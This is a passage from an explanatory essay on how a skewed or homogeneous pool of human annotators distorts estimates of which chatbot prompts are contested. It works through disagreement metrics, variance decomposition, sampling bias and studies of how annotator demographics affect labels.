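# How the makeup of an annotator pool distorts estimates of which prompts are contested

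## What is a contested prompt, and how is contestedness measured?

A contested prompt is a question or request to a language model that people disagree about because their values or beliefs differ. Developers usually look for such prompts by comparing labels from annotators, the people who label items for a dataset. They count a prompt as contested if its labels differ and as settled if they match, so the result depends on who the annotators are.

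Suppose a parent asks a chatbot, "Is it all right to smack my four-year-old when he misbehaves?", and the chatbot replies that smacking is always wrong and suggests other ways to set limits. The developer asks five annotators whether this response is acceptable. All five are graduates in their twenties who live in the same city, and all five accept it. Suppose also that 35 percent of the country's adults would have rejected it because they think a light smack is part of a normal upbringing. The developer would then classify the prompt as settled even though it is contested in the country as a whole.

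The annotator pool is everyone who labels a dataset. The pool here is homogeneous, meaning that its members are alike in traits that affect their labels. The reference population is the people whose disagreement the developer wants to know about, in this case the country's adults. A developer could instead choose the product's users or the inhabitants of several countries, and which prompts count as contested may change with that choice. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of eight countries in which people differed strongly over how harmful sexually explicit language is, while people in every country saw support for mass murder or human trafficking as very harmful.

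### Why developers sort prompts

Developers train chatbots partly on preference labels, each of which records which of two responses to a prompt an annotator prefers. From many such labels a developer trains a reward model, which gives every response a single score, and then adjusts the chatbot so that it produces higher-scoring responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual statistical model, which goes back to Bradley and Terry:

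P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. If 60 percent of the annotators prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The formula has no term for the annotator who gave the label. Liu and colleagues point out that it assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism, and that a developer who ignores their differences can build a chatbot that fits its target population poorly.

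Training then exaggerates the split. The standard objective includes a penalty of strength τ that keeps the chatbot near its starting behaviour. The best solution multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^(gap/τ). If τ is 0.1, for illustration, and the starting odds are even, a 60–40 split among annotators becomes odds of about 58 to 1 for A. This hardly matters when the choice is between two recipes, but on smacking it means that two-fifths of the annotators almost never see their view in the chatbot's answers.

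Cost is another reason to know which prompts divide people before training on them. Human labels are expensive, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reported that training on a language model's preferences gave results comparable to training on people's. A language model could therefore label the prompts that have a settled answer, leaving people to label those on which values differ, where one model's judgment is a poor substitute for a range of opinions.

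Existing pipelines resemble this but don't quite do it. *RLTHF* (2025) leaves the easier items to a language model and sends people the hard ones, but it sorts by difficulty rather than values. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had language models tag pairs of responses for objectivity and controversiality; about 74 percent were rated low in controversy and 6 percent high. Language models working alone matched the project's human labels on 75 percent of objective pairs and 63 percent of subjective ones. For people working without such models, the drop was much smaller, from 81 to 76 percent. This seems to support keeping people on the subjective pairs, but the team gave its annotators the objective, uncontroversial pairs first and discarded pairs that an annotator could not decide. The human labels also came from fewer than 20 people, including some of the paper's authors,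 so these percentages measure agreement with a very small group.

### Why annotators disagree

Conflicting values are only one reason annotators disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects real prompts on which annotators split. Values conflict over a prompt that asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, where one response rejects the idea and the other offers some ways. Another prompt is ambiguous. It tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program), and one response gives an in-character introduction while the other imitates the command line. Both are fair readings of the request. When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other 53, so the choice depends largely on taste in style. Annotators can also disagree because some of them make errors,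 such as missing a false statement in a response.

Here, a prompt counts as contested only if people disagree about it because their values or beliefs conflict. Such conflicts are not always easy to tell apart from differences in stylistic taste. An annotator who prefers the shorter answer about the pet may like brevity or may resent a lecture. But the distinction matters, because style alone can divide people almost evenly. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gathered 25 labels for each item on open-ended requests that have many good answers, and often found high disagreement. If 13 people prefer one metaphor about time and 12 prefer another, that split alone does not make the request contested.

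Labels alone do not show why annotators disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) separates systematic variation, which follows from stable features of the text, the task or the annotator, from random variation, such as a careless click. Both can produce the same 3–2 split. A developer can compute measured disagreement, the spread of labels from a particular set of annotators, but has to examine the item separately to decide whether differences in values caused it.

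### The measures on one small set of labels

Suppose the same five annotators judge one response to each of four prompts. The labels are again invented.

| Prompt and response | Accept–reject | Minority share p | Pairwise disagreement 2p(1−p) | Entropy (bits) | Does anyone dissent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smacking a child: "never" | 5–0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Reading a teenager's messages: "yes, if worried" | 4–1 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.72 | yes |
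| Reporting a neighbour who works without a permit: "don't" | 3–2 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.97 | yes |
| Boiling point of water at sea level: "90 °C" | 0–5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The minority share p is the fraction of annotators who gave the less common label. Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the five differ, if the first is put back before the second is drawn. If the first is not put back, the result is the share of annotator pairs who disagree, which is 4 out of 10 for the teenager's messages. The two versions are nearly equal when there are hundreds of annotators. Entropy, −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), measures the uncertainty about a label picked at random, from 0 when annotators are unanimous to 1 when they split evenly.

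For yes-or-no labels, these measures always rank prompts in the same order, but they give different weight to a small minority. When one annotator in five dissents, entropy reaches 72 percent of its maximum, pairwise disagreement 64 percent and the minority share 40 percent. A developer who sets a cut-off at half the maximum will therefore flag the teenager's messages using entropy or pairwise disagreement, but not using the minority share.

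The rule "any annotator dissents" is cruder, and its result depends heavily on how many people the developer asks. If 10 percent of a large pool would reject a response, five randomly chosen annotators will split 41 percent of the time, and 25 will split 93 percent of the time.

When annotators rate on a scale from 1 to 5, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) also reflects how far apart their ratings are. Ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 and of 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 have the same entropy, 0.97 bits, but their variances are 3.84 and 0.24.

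All of these describe a single item. Krippendorff's alpha describes a whole dataset. It is an agreement score corrected for chance, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the share of disagreeing pairs within each prompt, averaged over the prompts: (0 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0)/4 = 0.25. Expected disagreement is the share of disagreeing pairs among all 20 labels, whichever prompt they belong to. With 12 acceptances and 8 rejections it is 0.505, so alpha is about 0.5. If the last response were corrected to "100 °C", so that all five accepted it, observed disagreement would still be 0.25 because the labels on the divisive prompts would be the same. But 17 of the 20 labels would now be acceptances, so expected disagreement would fall to 0.27 and alpha to 0.07. Alpha is therefore useful for judging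 a labelling exercise as a whole, but not for deciding which prompts to send to people.

### From responses to prompts

Annotators can rate a prompt directly, for example by marking how harmful a request is. In preference data they label the responses instead, and those labels can miss disagreement about the prompt. Suppose two replies to the parent's question both condemn smacking, but one is longer. Annotators who approve of smacking dislike both. If they are asked to compare the replies, they may pick the shorter one, as other annotators do, and the conflict of values doesn't appear in the data. If they rate each reply separately, they give both a 1 where other annotators give both a 5, and the conflict shows up as variance in the ratings.

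Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement in both comparisons and ratings. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the difference between an annotator's two ratings as that annotator's preference. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators favoured different responses, unless every annotator had at most a slight preference. This rule classified 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 as diverging, but the gap can't be attributed to the format alone, since the prompts and annotators also differed. Xu and Jurgens do report in their survey of the field that ratings and comparisons capture related but distinct judgments, and that finer scales produce more variation than two-way labels. Subtracting ratings also hides some disagreement, because an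 annotator who gives both responses a 1 and an annotator who gives both a 5 each end up with a difference of zero.

To score a prompt, a developer has to combine the scores of several responses. For WildBench, a set of real user prompts, Zhang and colleagues took responses from five leading language models and used a trained model to predict how annotators would rate each one. For each response, they multiplied the predicted probability of a 1, the lowest rating, by that of a 5, the highest, then averaged the five products. A response scores at most 0.25, when half the predicted ratings are 1s and half are 5s. The prompt's score therefore depends on what the five models write, and Jiang and colleagues found on 100 open-ended prompts that different models tend to write similar things. If all five gave nearly the same bland reply that takes no side, every annotator could rate it a 3 or a 4,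 and a divisive prompt would get a low score.

### Instructions

The question put to annotators also affects how much they disagree. Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive instructions, which invite disagreement by asking annotators for their own opinions, from prescriptive instructions, which suppress disagreement by asking them to apply a rule written by the dataset's creators.

To show the size of the effect, they randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and all three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The group asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" agreed 74 percent of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa (another chance-corrected score for a whole dataset) of 0.20. The group given detailed guidelines and asked "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" agreed 94 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group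 got the same question with only a short definition, and its kappa was 0.15. So the higher agreement came from the detailed guidelines, not the formal wording.

Annotators were assigned at random, so the jump from 0.20 to 0.78 is hard to attribute to who they were. High agreement under prescriptive instructions is evidence that people can apply the rule consistently. It doesn't show that they, or anyone else, think the rule is right. A developer who takes such agreement as a sign that a prompt is settled is mistaking consistent use of the guidelines for agreement about the prompt itself.

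### From the pool to the public

Even when the instructions are descriptive and the conflict is plainly about values, every measure above describes only the annotators who answered. The zeros for the smacking prompt are correct because those five people agree. We can conclude that the country agrees only if the five answer roughly as a cross-section of the country would. No formula in the table includes or tests that assumption.

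*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) draws on a distinction from the social sciences between random and systematic errors. Random errors make a measurement unreliable, so that repeating it gives different results. Systematic errors make it invalid, meaning that the score fails to reflect the concept no matter how often one repeats the procedure. If the developer asks the same five graduates again next month, or adds fifty more like them, the minority share will probably stay near zero, so the measurement is reliable but wrong about the country.

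Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, compare building a preference dataset to running a survey, which starts by defining the target population. Röttger and colleagues estimate that getting a representative picture of opinion on a single item takes dozens if not hundreds of annotators from the population of interest. Their example of a study on that scale had 641 annotators and only 15 items. MultiPref, by contrast, has four annotators per pair. Outsiders often cannot judge how much a pool might differ from the public, because the developers of major language models virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds after 2022, according to an analysis that Xu and colleagues cite.

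## How does the makeup of a pool change the disagreement it shows?

When a pool leaves out people who would have answered differently, the labels don't show their disagreement with everyone else. For accept-or-reject labels, a few lines of algebra give the exact size of this loss and show why a skewed pool sometimes makes a prompt look more contested than it is.

Suppose the reference population is a country where 70 percent of adults live in towns and 30 percent in villages, while the developer's pool is 95 percent townspeople and 5 percent villagers. These numbers are invented, but real pools can be more lopsided. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), the annotators for a 2022 Anthropic paper all lived in the United States, so the pool included no one living in any other country.

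### Disagreement within and between groups

Let w_g be the share of group g in a pool or population, and p_g the fraction of that group who would reject a reply. The overall rejection rate p is the sum of w_g p_g over all the groups. Pairwise disagreement is 2p(1−p), and half of it splits into two parts:

p(1−p) = Σ w_g p_g(1−p_g) + Σ w_g(p_g−p)²

The first sum is within-group disagreement, the average disagreement inside each group, weighted by group size. The second sum is between-group disagreement, which grows as the groups' rejection rates move away from the overall rate.

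The equation can be checked by multiplying out both sums, using the facts that the shares w_g add up to 1 and that Σ w_g p_g = p. The first sum becomes p − Σ w_g p_g². The second becomes Σ w_g p_g² − 2p² + p², or Σ w_g p_g² − p². Together they add up to p − p², which is p(1−p). The variance of ratings on a scale splits in the same way, with each group's variance in place of p_g(1−p_g).

If everyone in the pool belongs to one group, that group's rate is the pool's overall rate and the between-group sum is zero. The pool therefore shows none of the between-group disagreement, however large it is in the population. It shows only the disagreement within that group, which may be higher or lower than the average across groups.

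With two groups, A and B, the between-group sum simplifies to w_A w_B (p_A − p_B)². The product of the shares is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in the country but 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 in the pool. The pool therefore shows about 23 percent of the country's between-group disagreement on every prompt, however much townspeople and villagers differ.

The equation holds for any way of dividing people up, including ways unrelated to how they label. If left-handed and right-handed people reject a reply at the same rate, an entirely right-handed pool doesn't understate the disagreement. A pool's homogeneity distorts the estimate only when people who share its members' common trait label differently from people who don't, and we can't identify those traits from the equation.

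### Three replies

Suppose the developer wants to know how contested three replies are. In the first, a user asks whether it is wrong to shoot deer for sport, and the chatbot answers that it always is. In the second, a user asks whether to tell her sister that the sister's husband is having an affair, and the chatbot says yes. In the third, a user asks whether wolves should return to the local hills, and the chatbot again says yes. The last three columns of the table below give pairwise disagreement.

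| Reply | Townspeople who reject it | Villagers who reject it | Population (70/30) | Pool (95/5) | Equal quotas (50/50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting: "always wrong" | 5% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Affair: "tell her" | 20% | 20% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Wolves: "bring them back" | 50% | 95% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Nationally, 27.5 percent of adults would reject the hunting reply (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.80). That gives a pairwise disagreement of 0.40, made up of 0.16 within groups and 0.24 between them. In the pool, 8.75 percent would reject it, and disagreement falls to 0.16. Most of the drop comes from the between-group part, which shrinks to 0.05. The within-group part also falls, to 0.11, because townspeople mostly agree with each other about hunting and make up nearly the whole pool.

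Developers usually see a handful of labels per item rather than these underlying rates. Four people drawn at random from the country would split over the hunting reply 72 percent of the time, while four drawn from the pool would split 31 percent of the time. A developer who calls a prompt settled whenever four annotators from the pool agree will classify the hunting prompt as settled in more than two-thirds of attempts.

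Disagreement over the affair stays at 0.32 because townspeople and villagers reject that reply at the same rate. Hunting is more contested than the affair in the country as a whole, but in the pool the affair looks twice as contested as hunting. A developer who can afford human labels for only one of these prompts would therefore pick the less contested one. Entropy and the minority share give the same wrong order. Multiplying every score by the same factor to make up for the missing villagers would not change that order.

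For the wolves, the pool instead overstates disagreement, showing 0.50 when the true figure is 0.46. The between-group part still shrinks, from 0.085 to 0.019. But townspeople are evenly split over wolves while villagers are nearly unanimous, so giving townspeople more weight raises the within-group part from 0.379 to 0.480. A pool overstates disagreement whenever its overall rejection rate is closer to one half than the population's. Here the rates are 52 percent in the pool and 63.5 percent in the country. A developer therefore can't assume that true disagreement is at least as high as a skewed pool shows.

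A pool can even show exactly the right amount of disagreement but the wrong majority view. If 43 percent of townspeople and 83 percent of villagers would reject a reply, the rejection rate is 45 percent in the pool and 55 percent in the country. Pairwise disagreement is 0.495 in both, but most of the pool would accept a reply that most of the country would reject.

Without information about villagers, the developer can't work out how large the error is. Suppose the pool has no villagers and 5 percent of it rejects the hunting reply. The national rejection rate could then be anywhere from 3.5 percent, if no villager would reject it, to 33.5 percent, if every villager would. Pairwise disagreement could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.45, and more labels from townspeople would not narrow that range.

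### Equal quotas and the choice of population

Recruiting as many villagers as townspeople correctly ranks both hunting and wolves above the affair, but it wrongly ranks hunting above wolves. Villagers make up less than half of the country's adults, so equal quotas give them too much weight. The product of the shares rises to 0.25, its maximum for two groups, which inflates the between-group disagreement on every prompt by 19 percent. Hunting comes out at 0.49 instead of 0.40. Wolves come out at 0.40 instead of 0.46, because the villagers, who are nearly unanimous on that prompt, are overrepresented.

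Equal quotas still help measure each group's rejection rate accurately. The developer can then combine the rates in the right proportions, an idea related to the reweighting in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025).

The right proportions depend on the reference population, though, which can't be determined statistically. Suppose 90 percent of the chatbot's users live in towns. Disagreement among users is then 0.22 for the hunting reply and 0.32 for the affair. A developer who wants to describe the users would be right to rank the affair first, and one who wants to describe the country's adults would be right to rank hunting first.

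There are arguments for drawing the pool from a chatbot's users and for drawing it from the wider public. Users read the replies, and a company may feel responsible mainly to them. But villagers who never open the chatbot could have to live with a hunting ban that its answers helped make popular. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting how dataset creators obtain labels, accepts that there is no single correct way to put together a pool and treats the choice as highly consequential. The choice of population determines whose objections count, even if a developer makes it only by hiring whoever is available.

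Even a representative pool gives very little weight to small groups. If everyone in a group that makes up 1 percent of the country rejects a reply about its burial customs, and nobody else does, pairwise disagreement is only 0.02, so the reply would count as settled under almost any cut-off. Anyone who thinks the group's objection should count has to measure its rejection rate separately, which means recruiting far more of its members than a representative sample would contain. But *CrowdWorkSheets* cites work warning that including marginalised people in a dataset, without enough thought about how others will collect and use the data, can amount to "predatory inclusion".

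### Why more annotators don't remove the bias

A skewed pool is easy to confuse with a small sample because both can leave villagers out. Four annotators drawn from the 95/5 pool include no villager 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴). Four drawn from the country as a whole include none 24 percent of the time.

The result for any one prompt therefore depends partly on luck. When all four annotators are townspeople, an average of 10 percent of annotator pairs disagree about the hunting reply. When at least one is a villager, the average is 44 percent. Over many panels the luck evens out, and the average settles at 16 percent for the pool and 40 percent for the country. Drawing more panels doesn't remove this gap, because it comes from the recruitment.

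Adding annotators can make a wrong answer look certain. A thousand annotators from the pool would typically give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 10.5 percent for the share who reject the hunting reply, far below the true share of 27.5 percent. The table below shows what happens when the developer uses a fresh panel for each reply and asks which is more contested, hunting or the affair. The figures for 100 annotators are approximate.

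| Annotators per reply | Source of annotators | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Country | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| 4 | Pool | 14% | 41% | 45% |
| 100 | Country | 88% | 3% | 9% |
| 100 | Pool | under 1% | under 1% | 99% |

Larger panels usually correct the mistakes of smaller ones when the annotators come from the country, but when they come from the pool, the larger panels almost always make a mistake that the smaller ones make often.

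*Missing data as data* defines the effective sample size of a non-random sample as the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate. We can measure accuracy by mean squared error, which is bias squared plus variance. For the hunting reply, the pool's rejection rate is off by 18.75 percentage points, so the mean squared error can't fall below 0.1875², or about 0.035, however many annotators the developer hires. A random sample of m adults from the whole country has no bias and a mean squared error of 0.199/m, which is already lower when m is 6. Even a million annotators from this pool would therefore have an effective sample size of less than six.

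Survey researchers know this problem well. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys that estimated how many Indian adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine between May and September 2021. One used a non-random sample, typically of about 25,000 people. Even after weighting, it overestimated the vaccination rate by an average of 37 percent compared with data from the national vaccination portal. The other used a designed sample of about 2,700 people, and its average error was 14 percent. The smaller survey was also biased, but so much less that it was more accurate with about a ninth of the respondents.

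### How many ratings per item?

Several research groups have recently asked how to divide a fixed labelling budget between more items and more ratings per item. Their recommendations range from one rating per item to more than a hundred, mostly because their goals differed.

Some of this work favours rating more items over collecting more ratings per item. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) ranked machine translation systems from professional translators' ratings. One rating on each of n documents gave a more repeatable ranking than two ratings on each of n/2 documents, though they didn't test more than two ratings per document. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that also favours labelling more items, provided the budget is large enough and particular assumptions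 about comparing two options hold.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for predicting the labels of whole panels in three collections of emotional dialogue. In one collection, the first additional label on an item cut the prediction error by 0.58 nats (a unit of log loss), and the second cut it by only 0.22. Spreading the budget over more items did better in all 15 budget comparisons, 14 of them statistically significant.

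This advice doesn't apply to finding contested prompts. Someone ranking translation systems wants an average over many documents, so one rater's quirks on one document hardly matter. But a single label on a prompt can't show disagreement about it.

Other studies find that telling two models apart often takes many more ratings. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted a simulator to real datasets and concluded that even 5 to 10 ratings per item are too few for many common metrics. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters to detect a difference in mean absolute error, which here compares a model's average response on each item with the raters' average.

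The best number of ratings per item depends on the metric used to compare models and on the statistic being minimised. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated a perfect model and a slightly worse one, and looked for the number of ratings per item that best separated them on the smallest sufficient budget. On three datasets about safety, toxicity and offensiveness, the best number was 1 or 2 for accuracy, which checks only whether the model's most common label matches the raters'. It was between 80 and 140 for total variation, which compares the full percentages of each label. Those numbers minimise the p-value, the probability of seeing such a large difference if the models were equally good. When the researchers instead minimised the width of the confidence interval for total variation, the best number on the same datasets was between 5 and 7.

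These simulations treated every rating as if it came from a new person. In practice the same annotator labels many items, and a strict annotator tends to be strict throughout. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this using DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people all rated for safety. One simulation drew raters separately for each conversation, and another kept the same raters across all conversations. Keeping the same raters raised the best number of ratings per conversation from 40 to 100.

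That result is narrower than it sounds. The researchers again looked for the lowest p-value on the smallest budget that could separate a perfect model from a worse one, this time randomly altering 30 percent of the worse model's responses. The best number rose from 40 to 100 for two of their eight metrics, mean absolute error and Jensen–Shannon distance, which both compare distributions of labels. It stayed at 40 for accuracy, recall and F1 (a score that combines precision and recall). When they altered only 20 percent of the responses, the best number for the same two metrics rose from 80 to 100.

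One hundred ratings per conversation was also the largest number they tried, so the optimum could be higher. At that number, the budget of 1,000 ratings covers only ten conversations. That may be enough to show that one model is worse than another, but a developer with thousands of prompts to sort can't learn much about most of them from ten.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) provides the most useful evidence for that developer because it concerns which items divide people. Kohli used 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 annotators had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Entropy computed from 3 of the 100 annotators had a correlation of 0.44 with entropy computed from all of them. The correlation was 0.74 with 10 annotators and 0.85 with 20.

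Kohli then trained language models on labels from different numbers of annotators. Compared with training on the majority label alone, using 3 annotators gave 51 percent of the improvement that using 100 did in predicting which items people disagree about, and using 20 gave 89 percent. Matching the overall percentages of each label was easier, and 10 annotators gave 91 percent of the improvement on that measure. A few people can usually show which label is most common, but it takes many more to measure how large the minorities are. An exploratory test on a larger DICES dataset, with at least 58 safety raters per conversation, showed a similar pattern.

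Many datasets have only three to five labels per item, which is too few to rank individual prompts reliably, even if the pool is perfectly representative. The sentence pairs probably divide people more over wording than over values, so the exact numbers may not transfer. The safety conversations are closer to what chatbot developers care about, and there too 3 annotators gave only 62 percent of the improvement, compared with 90 percent for 20.

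None of these studies tests what happens when the people who would disagree are missing. Homan and colleagues say their method estimates sampling error and "does not account for sampling bias". Kohli notes that the results could differ with another pool, and the study's held-out check drew its 80 training annotators and 20 test annotators from the same 100 people. Collecting the recommended number of ratings can therefore help the developer in the village example measure the pool's 0.16 more precisely, but it can't bring the figure any closer to 0.40.

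Larger panels do make the villagers' view easier to notice. A hundred annotators from the 95/5 pool include five villagers on average, and about four of them would reject the hunting reply. If the dataset records where each annotator lives, the developer may notice this and ask more villagers. A panel of four from the same pool usually includes no villagers.

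## Do annotators' backgrounds and beliefs change their labels?

Leaving villagers out of a pool distorts the estimate only if they would have answered differently. Researchers have therefore looked for traits that predict different labels. In the studies below, which all used annotators in the United States, labels for some kinds of text differed considerably with annotators' political outlook and attitudes to race. Race, gender and age usually shifted the average label only slightly, and it is less clear whether such small shifts can distort a dataset.

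### Prejudice, dialect and swearing

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, ran two studies of how offensive and how racist people find social media posts. In the first, 641 annotators from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each rated the same 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, including one whose writer doesn't like Black doctors. Five were in African American English, a set of dialects common among Black Americans. Five contained swear words but no slurs, such as a complaint about mosquito bites. Each post had only one of these features, so the researchers could tell which one annotators were reacting to.

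After rating the posts, the annotators answered questions about seven attitudes and gave their race, gender and politics. The scale for racist beliefs measures agreement with statements such as "Discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States". Another scale covers language purism, the view that there is a correct way to use English. The table gives correlations between some of these traits and each annotator's average rating of the five posts in a category. A dash means the correlation was not significant.

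| Trait | Anti-Black posts, "offensive" | Anti-Black posts, "racist" | African American English, "racist" | Swearing, "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Belief in unrestricted speech | −0.39 | −0.47 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
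| Language purism | −0.15 | −0.17 | – | 0.11 |

Annotators with stronger racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts much less racist and the posts in African American English slightly more racist. Conservatives were more tolerant than liberals of the anti-Black posts and less tolerant of the swearing.

Race and gender mattered less than racist beliefs and politics. Black annotators gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white annotators gave them 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. Women rated the same posts 0.32 standard deviations higher than men. When we convert these gaps and the correlations into shares of variance, racist beliefs account for about 26 percent of the variance in how offensive annotators found the anti-Black posts, politics for 14 percent, gender for 2 or 3 percent and race for 1 percent. The figure for race is low partly because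 only 13 percent of the annotators were Black. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly on the posts in African American English, although the researchers had expected them to.

The second study was closer to ordinary labelling. Its 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. Annotators with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist (coefficient −0.185). Conservatives again rated posts in African American English as more racist (0.206), and this time also as more offensive (0.143). Neither race nor gender had a significant effect on any category.

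The coefficients in the second study look smaller partly because it used single ratings and one question per attitude. The correlations in the first study used averages over five posts and attitude scales with several questions, which reduce some of the noise in people's answers. With 173 people, the second study could also have missed a modest effect of race.

### Comparing demographic groups

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) compared three separate pools of Americans aged 18 to 35. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 comments on news articles. The researchers chose two-thirds of the comments for mentioning African American or LGBTQ people.

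On average, the pools barely differed. The odds of a control annotator rating a comment as toxic were 0.957 times the odds for an LGBTQ annotator. The ratio with African American annotators was 0.986, which was not significantly different from 1. The gaps were widest for threats, where the ratios were 0.82 with the LGBTQ pool and 0.71 with the African American pool.

Recruitment may have narrowed these gaps. Candidates took a test with set answers about what counts as toxic, and the recruiting company chose those who scored highest. The test left out ambiguous examples about the two groups, but it could still have excluded people with unusual ideas of toxicity.

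Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, used a sample that matched the US population in sex, age and race. Their dataset, POPQUORN, includes 13,036 ratings by 262 participants of how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments are, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how much several groups' ratings differed from a reference group's, with the comment and the other traits held constant.

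| Group | Reference group | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Asian | +0.18 |
| White | Asian | −0.10 |
| Hispanic | Asian | −0.41 |
| Women | Men | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Non-binary people | Men | −0.24 |
| Aged 25–29 | Aged 18–25 | −0.19 |
| Aged 60–64 | Aged 18–25 | +0.31 |
| Over 65 | Aged 18–25 | +0.12 |

Black participants rated the same comment about 0.29 points higher than white participants did. Women and men gave almost the same ratings. The similarity between women and men needn't contradict Sap and colleagues, who found a gender gap only for anti-Black posts, and only in their first study.

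The statistically significant differences may be less certain than they look. Each participant rated 50 comments, and the statistical model treats those ratings as independent evidence about the participant's group. If personal habits such as strictness accounted for 10 percent of the remaining variance, the true margins of error would be about 2.4 times as wide, and the difference between Black and Asian participants would no longer be significant. A few strict individuals could also explain why people aged 60 to 64 rated much more harshly than the youngest group, while people in their late fifties gave the same ratings as the youngest group.

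Differences between groups don't always come from values. Pei and Jurgens also gave people a reading test that involved finding answers in a passage. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those with only a high school education.

### From online comments to chatbot prompts

Annotators in those three studies judged posts and comments written for other people. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, January 2026) is closer to the problem of contested prompts because its annotators rated requests to a chatbot. The researchers had a language model write more than 62,000 prompts, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful, and selected 150, mostly from the middle of that range. A hundred annotators each rated all 150 for harm from 0 to 100, imagining that the chatbot would give a helpful and accurate answer.

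The researchers recorded ten demographic traits and 21 psychological measures, including values, moral concerns and empathy. They condensed the psychological measures into three factors. Together, the traits and factors explained 2.3 percent of the variance in the ratings. Adding combinations of traits, such as politics together with experience of online abuse, raised the figure to 6.9 percent. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved child harm or crime, explained 27 percent.

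Annotators who had seen more abuse online or who used social media more often gave higher ratings. Men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation did not significantly predict ratings by themselves.

The 27 percent mostly reflects differences in how harmful the prompts are, not disagreement among annotators. Contestedness depends on how differently people rate the same prompt, which can account for at most the other 73 percent. Traits account for at least 3 percent of that remainder, or about 9 percent with their combinations, so they explain somewhat more of the disagreement than the headline figures suggest.

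However, the figure for combinations is probably too high. Thirteen traits and factors form 78 pairs, so the model had 91 possible predictors for the habits of only 100 people. Li and colleagues used a method that discards weak predictors, but some of the 24 it kept could still reflect quirks of these particular annotators.

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, found a link of similar size in a different task. They asked 34 annotators to label posts about the 2024 US election, answering yes or no for each of five categories. Annotators' ideology was most strongly linked to the label "speculation", which covers bold claims without credible evidence. Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, was 0.27, which means that ideology accounts for about 7 percent of the variance in this yes-or-no label.

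That result comes from only 34 annotators, six of whom called themselves conservative or very conservative. Centrists used the label most, and the trend from left to right was weak, at about −0.07. The significance test treats roughly 3,000 labels as independent even though they came from the same 34 people. If personal habits accounted for 30 percent of the variance, sorting these annotators into five groups at random would typically produce a Cramér's V of about 0.19.

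Wang and colleagues found that annotators further to the right used the label "hate speech" more often, with a correlation of about 0.14. Sap and colleagues seem to have found the opposite for anti-Black posts. However, Wang and colleagues used a different definition, which included personal attacks on politicians, so annotators in the two studies may have been reacting to different targets.

### Can small average effects matter?

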